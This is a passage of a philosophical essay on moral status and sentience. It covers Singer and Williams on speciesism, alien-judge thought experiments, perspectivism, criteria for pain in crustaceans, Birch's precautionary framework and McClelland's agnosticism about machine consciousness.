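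Singer (2011), in the chapter *Equality for Animals?* of *Practical Ethics*, explains that equal consideration of interests does not mean treating everyone alike. A slap that makes a baby cry may hardly hurt a horse, so it is worse to slap the baby. But Singer thinks it would be equally wrong, without a good reason, to hit the horse hard enough to hurt it as much as the slap hurts the baby, perhaps with a heavy stick. Someone dying of cancer usually suffers more than a mouse with the same disease, because the person understands more of what is happening. A captured wild animal may suffer more than a prisoner of war, because nobody can explain to it that its captors mean no harm. The principle does not refer to the judge's species, so aliens who knew the same facts could apply it to us and get the same result.

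Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death. He first denied that people who favour humans must think humans are more important in the scheme of things. He thought there was no such scheme. In his view, even people who feel insignificant because the universe is so large assume a cosmic scale of importance and place humans very low on it. Williams thought that humans matter more *to us*, and that this doesn't depend on any such scale.

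Critics answer that "she's one of us" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replied that racists who had to justify themselves rarely cited race alone. They also made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep the racist system going. In contrast, people who hear that there are humans in a burning building send help without needing to know anything else about them. It is hard to see why humans having language and culture should explain why we eat other animals and not one another. Williams also asked why self-awareness or rationality should count morally if being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count for the same reason.

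Williams then questioned whether anyone could be as impartial about suffering as Singer recommends. Utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thought that taking on all this suffering as vividly as one's own would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer replied in 2009 that Williams had left out happiness, and that an observer who also took in the world's pleasures would have to be an extreme pessimist to want the planet destroyed.

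Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes this reply but sides with Williams. He compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. He doubts that any sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever joys came with it. He may be right, but equal consideration doesn't require anyone to bear it. A judge can give two victims' injuries equal weight when awarding damages without feeling either victim's pain.

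None of this commits Williams to the stronger claim. He considered concern for animals part of a human outlook, pointed out that we call it "humane", and thought opponents of speciesism were often right about particular policies. Grau likewise finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing, and allows that an animal could sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

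### The alien rulers

Animals can't argue about how humans treat them, so Williams ended by imagining aliens who can. Some have faces that seem to seethe with worms, but they are kind and want to live quite closely with us. Others are reasonably good-looking and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

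Williams expected humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thought we already use this idea whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. We never have to state it, he thought, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

In a harder version of the case, Williams imagined fair-minded, well-informed aliens who conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Humans who want to justify everything by principles they share with the aliens might have to agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

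Singer answered that he is "on the side that does what is right". He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find no alternative to removing us, but said that if it were true, we should reject the tribal instinct to resist. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resisting even if morality did not. Grau objects that this abandons the moral question.

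The case shows how much an impartial standard could demand, which is a reason to check the standard carefully before accepting it. But Williams's last aliens don't deny that humans have moral status. He describes them as fair-minded, and they have presumably counted our interests before deciding against us. The example therefore tests whether we may favour ourselves when an impartial judge would decide against us, not whether anyone may ignore the interests of outsiders.

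### The parity problem

Most aliens would be less conscientious, and Williams's defence of humans seems to suit them just as well:

1. The fact that someone is human gives humans a reason to favour them.
2. That reason comes from the human point of view, since the universe does not rank species.
3. Aliens also have a point of view, so the fact that someone is one of them gives them a reason of the same kind.
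4. So if our reason entitles us to disregard outsiders, theirs entitles them to disregard us.

Someone who says that pigs don't matter because they aren't human has to let aliens say the same about us. But someone who merely favours humans, like the woman at the river, only has to let aliens favour aliens.

Williams cannot rely entirely on this answer, because of his view of reasons. As Grau explains it, someone has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what already motivates them, including their loyalties, projects and emotional reactions. On this view, if no amount of reflection would make some aliens care about outsiders, they have no reason to spare us.

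Williams can accept this without contradiction. Two football teams can each have a reason to win without either being irrational. He thought it would be crazy to debate the aliens' rights if they proposed to eat us. He quoted Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist, who said that the tiger attacking him was in the right, that he was also in the right to strike it down, and that he was defending himself rather than his right.

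The drawback is that we could not tell these aliens that they were overlooking a reason. They could agree that the woman's toothache is horrible for her and still have no reason to stop causing it. We could fight them and condemn them by our own values, but our condemnation would be irrelevant to their decision. Singer may not be able to persuade them either, but he can say that they are mistaken, because her pain is as bad as a similar pain of theirs.

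Williams's view also makes it harder to object to some forms of racism. Savulescu points out that racists could use race exactly as Williams uses humanity, preferring their own race without making false claims about intelligence. Grau replies that Williams was describing how prejudices like racism have usually worked, and never claimed that their difference from the prejudice in favour of humans justified the latter. That is fair to Williams, but he still needs another objection to racists who openly prefer their own race. He cannot object to the form of their reason, because his own has the same form, but he can say that racial loyalty conflicts with things most of us care about more deeply.

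One way to avoid parity is to adopt a standard that both species could share. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) argues that an advanced and moral civilisation would not experiment on humans, because it would recognise us as fellow moral agents. This protects adult humans but not babies, who aren't moral agents, and the visitors might set the threshold above us. Savulescu accepts something close to this higher threshold. He holds that the right to life comes in degrees, that smarter people have more of it, and that we might have reason to create vastly superior beings rather than continue the human line.

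Williams wants us to be loyal to our own kind, but it is also unclear who belongs to it. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon, and expects we would hardly mind. Grau answers that these people would still be human in the everyday sense of the word, which is older than genetics. If so, the loyalty Williams defends depends partly on living together, and might eventually extend to aliens who had settled among us.

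### Moral status as a product of relationships

Williams holds that living together supports a special loyalty. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, philosophers of technology writing mainly about robots, go further and hold that moral status itself arises in relationships.

Coeckelbergh, in *Robot Rights?* (2010), objected to the usual practice of granting moral status to whatever has a chosen property, such as sentience. We disagree about which property matters, and because of the problem of other minds we can't be sure what has it. He proposed looking instead at how people and other entities live together. On his account, people give moral consideration within particular social relations, and an entity doesn't have it in isolation.

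In *Robot Rights* (2018), Gunkel drew on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that another being makes a demand on us before we know what it is. Gunkel concluded that people respond to another being first and work out its properties afterwards. This is often true. For example, people who name a pig and let it into the house usually stop thinking of it as food, without having learned anything about its brain.

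The pig's sister on a factory farm feels as much as the pig does, but nobody has named her. If moral status comes from relationships, she has less of it because people have ignored her, which is a flaw in the theory. The theory would also leave out a castaway whom everyone has forgotten, or an undiscovered species in the deep sea. In Bisson's story, the aliens erase their records of humanity so that they never have to deal with us. If relationships were the source of moral status, erasing the records might remove the reason it was wrong to neglect us.

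Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can reply that a relationship need not be friendly, or even acknowledged. The farmer stands in a relation to the pig he confines, as Bisson's aliens do to the people they had already abducted. Gunkel also doesn't think that we may choose whose demands to hear. But a farmer stands in a similar relation to his tractor, and to explain why confining the pig is worse than locking up the tractor, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would have to mention something about the pig. And if merely possible relationships count, so that the castaway matters because somebody could meet him, the theory needs to say which things can be met as someone, and it would have to appeal to their properties to do so.

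Relationships create special duties, as the brother in the river shows, and they help people notice what a creature is like, as Shanahan's example of octopus research suggests. Both can be true even if relationships are not the source of moral status.

### Amerindian perspectivism

In the cases so far, one kind of being decides whether another counts as a person. The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro described a way of thinking in which every kind of being sees itself as a person. His article *Cosmological Deixis and Amerindian Perspectivism* (1998) drew on reports about many indigenous peoples of the Americas, particularly in the Amazon.

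According to these peoples, as Viveiros de Castro presents them, humans normally see themselves as humans and animals as animals. Jaguars also see themselves as humans, living in houses and following customs, and they see us as prey. Peccaries, the wild pigs that people hunt, see themselves as humans too, and see us as predators or dangerous spirits. Jaguars see manioc beer where we see blood, and vultures see grilled fish where we see maggots in rotting meat. Viveiros de Castro noted that the idea does not usually cover all animals and mostly concerns the great predators and the most important prey.

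Linguists call words such as "I" and "here" deictic, because their reference depends on who is speaking. Viveiros de Castro thought that words for "human" or "people" often work this way. On this view, a jaguar that calls itself human is no more mistaken than someone in another town who says "here".

He denied that this was relativism. A cultural relativist supposes there is one natural world, which different peoples represent differently. In perspectivism, all these beings represent things in the same way, in terms of beer, houses and kin, but the things they represent are different. He called this "multinaturalism", meaning one culture and many natures. Since these beings all have the same kind of soul, they see different things because of their bodies, by which he meant their way of life more than their anatomy, such as what they eat, how they move, and whether they live alone or in groups.

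This also separates perspectivism from the view that sentience depends on the observer. A hunter who sees a peccary as prey may still worry that it has a point of view. Viveiros de Castro compared this worry with the problem of other minds, although the hunter takes it for granted that the animal has a soul like his. He wonders whether, despite its different body, he is eating a person. Shamans may have to treat the meat to make it safe to eat.

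The people in this account kill members of other kinds to feed their own, without denying that those they kill are persons. They accept that a jaguar is in the same position and could kill them to feed its own. Their beliefs show that a community can favour its own kind while attributing a standpoint to many others, though these beliefs are not evidence about what jaguars experience.

Other anthropologists have disputed whether people in the Amazon think like this. Terence Turner, who worked for decades with the Kayapó of central Brazil, argued in *The Crisis of Late Structuralism* (2009) that Viveiros de Castro had misread the myths. In Kayapó myth, the jaguar once owned fire and humans took it. Turner thought such stories explain how animals and humans became different, so they don't imply that today's animals still think of themselves as human. An animal can have a spirit and a point of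 view without seeing itself as human. If Turner is right, perspectivism makes animals too much like us by assuming that every subject sees itself as human.

Alcida Ramos, in *The Politics of Perspectivism* (2012), objected that perspectivism turns many different peoples into a single Amerindian mind and draws attention away from their political struggles, including those over land. Her criticism is a reason not to cite "the Amerindian view" as though a survey had established it. It challenges Viveiros de Castro's claim to have found the view across a continent, but the logical possibility he described would remain even if few people held the view.

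### Whether a standard based on suffering reflects its makers

Singer holds that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing about it to take into account. This standard gives the same result whichever species applies it, but it could still reflect the species that devised it. Humans spend much of their lives seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, which may be why some of them have concluded that morality is about pleasure and pain. Singer's standard excludes the Vulcans imagined by Chalmers from moral consideration because they never feel good or bad.

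Chalmers would not kill five Vulcans to save one human, and thinks that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human. He supports this by imagining people whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. (Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, partly resembles them. She feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but has plenty of pleasant experiences.) If such people matter as much as anyone else, it would be odd if losing that last trace of feeling made them matter far less. If they already matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, a view Chalmers calls monstrous.

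The philosopher Declan Smithies replies that Vulcans may matter only through their effects on others, as a forest does. Chalmers answers that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else. Smithies also holds that without feelings there are no good reasons to act. He cites Radioman, an imaginary character who has a brute urge to turn on radios and gets nothing out of it. But Vulcans are not much like Radioman, because they advance science believing that it is important. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking, and argue that either can occur without the other. The philosopher Luke Roelofs accepts that Vulcans have moral status and suggests that moral status depends on having conscious states that motivate. Chalmers finds this more tenable but still too narrow, since it might leave out a being that only thought about mathematics.

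A Vulcan philosopher might base moral status on thought and projects. She could grant that adult humans have moral status and still see nothing wrong with hurting a newborn baby, who has no projects to interrupt. She would be mistaken about babies, and humans who dismiss Vulcans because they don't suffer may be making the corresponding mistake. It doesn't follow that pain is unimportant or that we overrate it because we happen to feel it. The capacity to suffer can be enough for moral status regardless of who proposes that standard, but the standard's human origin matters when people treat the capacity as a requirement.

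Chalmers's own proposal raises the same suspicion. He tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being some moral status, and that conscious thought gives it full status. He adds that evidence of conscious thought in animals might challenge this, and that further conditions might then be needed. Adding them without an independent reason would only keep humans at the top. Chalmers expects all or most conscious animals to have feelings, so for the animals we know, it makes little difference whether we require feeling or just consciousness. The choice could matter more for machines, which he thinks might become conscious without being able to suffer.

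### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that sentience, in the wide sense of phenomenal consciousness, probably has no special moral importance. He assumes that the mind is entirely physical. If so, he says, either phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, in which case nothing can matter because of it, or it exists but is quite different from how it seems when we introspect.

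In the second case, Kammerer has two objections to basing moral status on consciousness. One is that there may often be no fact about which creatures are conscious. In humans, consciousness would be whatever physical process accompanies our introspective reports, perhaps a way of broadcasting information in the brain. Other species have processes that are similar in some respects and different in others. Whether these are similar enough to count as consciousness would sometimes be a choice about how to use the word. Tomasik holds a similar view, since he thinks that calling something sentient partly projects our own values. Kammerer doubts that moral status can depend on such an arbitrary choice.

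Kammerer's other objection is that if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should also trust it less about pain's value, even though attending to a pain seems enough to make us sure that it is bad. He draws an analogy with people who obey God because God is perfectly good. If "God" turned out to be the name of some aliens running a simulation, these people would lose their reason to obey.

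Kammerer admits that philosophers who reject materialism, as Chalmers does, can escape both objections. Even materialists can resist the second. The woman with toothache might wrongly think that her pain is non-physical and still be right that it is bad, just as people knew that fire was hot long before they knew what it was. Kammerer answers that once introspection has misled us about so much, its defenders have to show that it is reliable about value. That is a reasonable request, though most people are surer that agony is bad than of any theory of introspection.

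Kammerer suggests that ethics could be based on desires instead. An animal's pain would be bad because the animal wants it to stop and that desire goes unsatisfied. He thinks we can define a desire by what it does, so scientists can find out from the outside what an animal wants. Judges very different from the animal could also use this standard. An alien that had never felt pain could learn what humans try to get and avoid without having to imagine what a toothache is like. Vulcans would count morally too, because they want things. A machine with goals but no experiences presumably would as well, which many people would consider a reason to reject the standard.

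On some views, even bacteria value certain conditions over others. Kammerer therefore does not expect desire to separate beings that matter from those that don't. He proposes a scale with many dimensions, which starts with the crudest ways of wanting something. At the top he puts the human kind of caring, in which people also want to keep the desires they have, so his scale again gives the highest place to something humans do well.

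Kammerer believes that a functional definition of desire avoids the arbitrary choices he finds in talk of consciousness, but somebody still has to choose the definition. If humans require a desire to involve some picture of the future, and aliens require only a tendency to keep moving towards a goal, they will disagree about whether a bacterium wants sugar, even after both watching it swim to the sugar.

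## How rival standards of sentience can be compared

If a human and an alien disagree about whether a bacterium wants sugar, watching it for longer won't settle the question. Nor can they appeal to a judge with no standpoint, because any third party would bring its own senses and its own idea of wanting. Even so, one standard of sentience may be better than another, because a standard can go wrong in ways that its own users can discover. Similarly, people can find out that their kitchen scales are faulty without owning a perfect set, for instance by adding a second identical bag of flour and checking whether the reading doubles.

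### Partial views of one world

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that scientists cannot transcend the human perspective. Every instrument detects only some features of the world, and every theory leaves something out. Michela Massimi has defended a more modest version of this view, which concerns only how people obtain knowledge of nature. Perspectival realism combines this idea with the claim that there is one shared world, which partial views can describe correctly or incorrectly. For example, an X-ray and a photograph of the same suitcase can both be accurate even though they look very different.

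Veit and Browning (2020), in *Perspectival pluralism for animal welfare*, apply the idea to three ways of judging how well an animal is doing. Some scientists look at its health, some at whether it can live as its wild relatives do, and some at how it feels. Their measures range from stress hormones to how hard the animal will work for something it prefers. The results can conflict. For example, many zoos used to keep animals in tiled cages, which were easy to disinfect but gave the animals little to do. Veit and Browning think there is no neutral viewpoint from which to weigh hygiene against boredom. They suggest trying several weightings and preferring the decisions that most of them recommend.

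This works for welfare because welfare has several parts, so one measure can be right about health while another is right about boredom. But if one judge says that a crab feels pain and another says that it feels nothing, they disagree about the same thing, and at most one of them is right. Each may still know something true about the crab's nerves or behaviour that the other has missed, which is a good reason to compare their evidence. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when humans devised all of them, just as a thousand balls drawn from one urn may tell us little about the balls in another.

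At one point Veit and Browning find it hard to resist the relativist conclusion that, for individual models, "anything goes". Their own reasoning shows how to resist it, because they use one clear case to expose a fault in a standard. They reject physical health as a complete measure of welfare because a perfectly healthy animal can be bored and lonely.

### Two checks

Clear cases can also expose faulty standards of sentience. If a standard mentions the judge's own kind, we can test it by imagining a different kind of judge who applies the matching rule about its own kind. The standard is faulty if that judge would have to exclude a being we know to be sentient, such as a human. We can call this the reversal check. Nagel's reply to the Martians worked this way, and the check extends it to any such rule.

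The contrast check uses cases where we know, or have good reason to think, that some processing is conscious and some is not. A good standard should rely on a feature that accompanies the conscious processing. Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but can guess where a light is much better than chance. Researchers call this blindsight, though some suspect that a faint conscious vision remains. In 2008, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man who had lost the main visual area on both sides of his brain and still walked round obstacles in a corridor. General anaesthesia gives a broader contrast, since it normally removes experience while the heartbeat and many other processes continue.

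| Standard | Reversal check | Contrast check |
|---|---|---|
| Being made of the judge's material | Fails: a silicon judge would exclude humans | Fails: an anaesthetised patient is made of the same material as before |
| Moving at the judge's pace | Fails: a very slow judge would exclude humans | Fails: vision that a person doesn't experience can guide walking at an ordinary pace |
| Complex behaviour | Passes only if the required level doesn't rise with the judge's own abilities | Mixed: anaesthesia stops it, but blindsight can guide fairly complex movement |
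| Flexible response to harm | Passes if the judge can recognise what harms a human | Does best, provided that reflexes don't count |
| Everything is sentient | Passes: it excludes nobody | Fails: it gives the same answer before and during anaesthesia |

The timescale studies suggest that pace may slightly influence people's impressions of sentience, though nobody defends it as a theory of sentience. Complex behaviour is safer as a reason to attribute sentience, which is how Schwitzgebel and Pober use behavioural sophistication, than as a requirement. Requiring it would exclude newborn babies, even if the judge were human. Requiring flexible responses to harm could similarly exclude Jo Cameron, who feels no physical pain and may show few such responses, but is plainly sentient.

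Someone who thinks that everything is sentient can reply that the particles in an anaesthetised patient still have experiences even though the patient has none. They would then need a rule for when particles together form a subject, and both checks would apply to that rule too. The narrower claim that all living things are sentient has the same problem, because the patient is alive throughout.

Both checks can reveal faults in a standard, but passing them doesn't show that it is correct. Similarly, scales that double their reading for two identical bags of flour may still read 10% too heavy. The contrast check also relies on what people report, so humans can run it only on human cases, at least to begin with. Aliens would have to use their own cases, and might find that a different feature separates conscious from unconscious processing in them.

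### Eight criteria for pain in animals

Animal researchers have already revised one standard in roughly this way. In *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) started from seven criteria for pain that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. They thought some criteria were too narrow, because these had been designed with vertebrates in mind and gave weight to opioid receptors and to a brain centre resembling the human cortex. They thought others were too easy to meet. A person who touches a hot stove starts to pull away before it hurts, so a similar reaction in an animal would not indicate pain. Even jellyfish, which have no central nervous system, can become more sensitive after a harmful stimulus.

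Crump and colleagues replaced the list with the eight criteria used in the 2021 review of octopuses. The table shows how confident they are that true crabs meet each criterion, and adds what a creature needs to meet it.

| Criterion | Confidence for true crabs | What the creature needs |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors for harmful stimuli | High | Sensory receptors |
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | A brain |
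| Nerve pathways from those receptors to those regions | Low | Nerves and a brain |
| Natural chemicals or drugs that change its response to harm | Very high | A nervous system that chemicals can affect |
| Weighing harm against reward | Low | Something to gain and something to lose |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Very high | A body with parts it can protect |
| Learning to predict harm or avoid it in new ways | High | Memory, and something that can harm it |
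| Valuing painkillers when injured | Very low | Painkillers that work on it |

Meeting five or six criteria with high or very high confidence counts as strong evidence of sentience, and meeting three or four counts as substantial evidence. Low confidence usually means few people have studied the question. Penaeid shrimps, which are farmed in large numbers, meet only the criterion about receptors with high confidence, so whether they are sentient is unknown. The evidence about crabs and their relatives led the British government to add decapods to its animal welfare bill.

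In one test of whether animals weigh harm against reward, hermit crabs traded off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. This is hard to explain as a simple reflex. But Crump and colleagues acknowledge that even a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can make simple trade-offs and learn in simple ways. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, add that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board, presumably without feeling anything.

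The biologist Marian Dawkins objected more generally that many animals might resemble humans in "unconscious mode". Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, replied that they had found no evidence of people unconsciously weighing injury against reward, tending a wound flexibly or seeking painkillers in sophisticated ways. This reply uses the contrast check, whose result can change with new evidence. A 2007 study seemed to show that people could learn from rewards linked to signals they had not consciously seen, but later work suggested that they couldn't. After further criticism, Crump and colleagues proposed to stop counting the simplest kind of learning as evidence of sentience, because humans can probably do it unconsciously.

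Even if humans can do something only consciously, another species might have evolved an unconscious way of doing it. Crump and colleagues concede this for any single ability but think it less likely for the whole set. It might be better to look for a contrast between conscious and unconscious processing within the animal itself. In trace conditioning, an animal has to link two signals separated by a pause, and some studies suggest that humans can do so only if they are aware of the signals. Researchers could distract a bee, or hide the first signal among others, and see whether this kind of learning stops while simpler kinds continue. Crump and colleagues agree that such a result would be compelling. The choice of test would still depend on findings in humans, but the evidence of a difference between two kinds of processing would come from the bee.

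### Which criteria assume an animal body

Suppose human scientists grade silicon aliens on this list. The aliens could not meet the criteria about brain regions, nerve pathways, neurotransmitters and painkillers if these are read literally. If we also count the receptors as parts of a nervous system, three criteria are left, about weighing harm, protecting the body and learning. The aliens could meet all three, which would be substantial evidence of sentience, the same grade that hermit crabs and their close relatives received. This grade seems oddly low for beings that can build a spaceship, but it doesn't exclude them. If the aliens graded us on a matching list based on their own anatomy, we would presumably get the same middling grade. The list therefore passes the reversal check, with some loss of information.

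In *Sentience in decapods*, Woodruff (2022) suggests that four of the criteria could serve for sentience in general: the three that the aliens could meet, and the combining of information from several senses. The aliens could also meet the fourth if we replaced "brain" with "any part that combines such information", but so could a phone, which combines signals from its camera and microphone. Removing each anatomical detail makes the list fairer to unfamiliar bodies, but also makes it easier for things that probably feel nothing to qualify. Crump and colleagues warn that their reasons for choosing the criteria may not hold outside evolved living things, and say that anyone who applies the criteria to AI should reassess each one.

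### Birch's precautionary framework

Jonathan Birch, who helped develop the eight criteria, doubts that people have to settle who is sentient before deciding what to do. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes asking whether something is a "sentience candidate". Something qualifies if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. He uses "sentient" in the narrow sense, for beings that can feel good or bad. Something is an "investigation priority" if human activity affects it and the evidence falls short but more research could change that. On his account, all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects are candidates, while spiders, snails, insect larvae and large language models are investigation priorities.

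Birch sets a deliberately low bar, but he argues that being unable to rule out sentience is not enough to meet it, because nobody can conclusively rule it out for anything. He excludes single cells, brain-dead patients and disconnected spinal cords because only speculative theories imply that they are sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question where he sets the bar. He takes seriously the theory that a vertebrate's midbrain is enough for sentience, but treats plant sentience as speculation, even though some scientists defend it. Both critics find it unclear why the evidence for the midbrain theory counts and the evidence for plant sentience doesn't.

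Once something is a candidate for sentience, three principles apply. People should avoid causing gratuitous suffering, consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk, and decide on these precautions through informed, inclusive and democratic processes. Birch favours panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, objects that this division of labour underplays the values already present in the science. Birch does grant that deciding which possibilities are irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgment.

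Lists of outward signs are least reliable for systems that have learned the signs from people. Birch calls this the gaming problem, and it overlaps with the problem of consciousness mimics. He mentions robotic patients at Imperial College London, whose faces show pain when trainee doctors press too hard. Someone who didn't know this might be horrified, although the robot only converts pressure into an expression. For AI, he would therefore look inside the system for "deep computational markers", such as a global workspace that emerged during training without anyone designing it.

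### McClelland's agnosticism

Even a marker that nobody can fake may mean nothing outside living things. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, imagines a future AI built on the same principles as current systems, which has every indicator property on the list by Butlin and colleagues. In an animal, these would be strong evidence of consciousness. He argues that in this machine they would be no evidence at all:

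1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that tells us why some processes come with experience and others don't.
2. Without a deep explanation, we can't justify a verdict on whether such an AI is conscious.
3. So we can't justify a verdict.

The second premise needs the most defence. Suppose that experiments on people show that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Broadcasting might be enough wherever it occurs, or it might work only in a living body. Every experiment on an organism fits both possibilities, so we cannot extend the result to machines without hitting what McClelland calls an "epistemic wall". Babic and Wilson argued along similar lines, but McClelland applies the point equally to people who say that consciousness must be biological, because they have not shown that life is necessary either. He concludes that the evidence supports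 no level of confidence in either direction, which is different from saying that the odds are even. He thinks a scientific revolution might one day get us over the wall, but he sees no sign of one.

McClelland accepts that scientists can estimate how likely octopuses are to be conscious, but not that they can do so for machines. Yet the same doubt applies to octopuses, since broadcasting might produce consciousness only in a brain built like ours. He could reply that common ancestry gives some support to inferences about animals, but living aliens wouldn't share our ancestry, so by that standard we couldn't estimate how likely they are to be conscious either. The neuroscientist Megan Peters treats the difference as one of degree, and lowers the initial probability of consciousness as things become less like us. McClelland's argument doesn't establish the difference in kind that he insists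 on.

McClelland also treats current language models differently from the imagined AI. He thinks we may deny that they are conscious, because their training explains why they talk about feelings. But, as with any consciousness mimic, this explanation only removes a reason for thinking they are conscious. To deny that they are, he must also start with a low probability that they are conscious, and it is hard to see why he could do so for a language model but not for the imagined AI.

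Birch's more practical reply is that he need not show that computation is enough for consciousness, only that this is a realistic enough possibility to justify discussing precautions. McClelland answers that nobody can tell which precautions are proportionate without some idea of how likely sentience is. McClelland suggests asking what a system would experience if it were conscious. A conscious self-driving car, for example, might perceive the road but have no thoughts about its destination. We can build a system without worrying about its suffering if its experiences would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, but we should not build it if they would be either.

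This would allow much useful AI, and it avoids guessing at a probability. But scientists learn which states are pleasant or unpleasant by studying people and animals. If evidence from organisms can't show which states of a machine are conscious, it is doubtful that it can show which ones would be unpleasant. McClelland could reply that working out the content of an experience is easier than explaining why there is any experience, but he would still be using evidence from organisms to draw conclusions about machines.

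### The costs of getting it wrong

At 26, Kate Bainbridge developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful it had been when staff suctioned her airway, and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Nobody had explained her feeding tube to her. Birch begins his book with her case, and in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) he argues that people in charge have often ignored serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. He thinks that wrongly attributing sentience also has drawbacks, since precautions take money and attention, but that these are often less serious and easier to control.

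Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that the doctors should have sedated Bainbridge, but they point out that this conclusion needs no special rule about caution. Ordinary weighing of odds favours sedation because it had little downside and might have prevented great suffering. A distinctively precautionary rule would sometimes require more, as in their example of someone who gives up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only 5. They also question which mistake a cautious person should fear most. A ban on some kinds of fishing protects fish that may feel pain, but it restricts the liberty of people who certainly do. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, keep an evidence threshold for invertebrates but look for revisions that would produce fewer false positives.

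Insects are so numerous that wrongly affirming or denying their sentience would be an enormous mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the insect population at about 10¹⁹. If each insect had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects together would count for as much as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Ignoring them would then be a moral disaster, but if insects feel nothing, a society that gave them priority would sacrifice human interests for no benefit.

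Citizens' panels would almost certainly not give insects priority, and their members would all be human. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that if seats depended on a species' numbers, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects could have about a hundred representatives for each human one, even if their chance of being sentient were only 10%. They imagine handing the decision to a visiting alien who knows our science and ethical theories, and doubt that it would put humans first. The parity problem also applies here, because humans who reject the alien's decision out of loyalty to their own kind would have to allow other species the same excuse. One of the two philosophers is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this.
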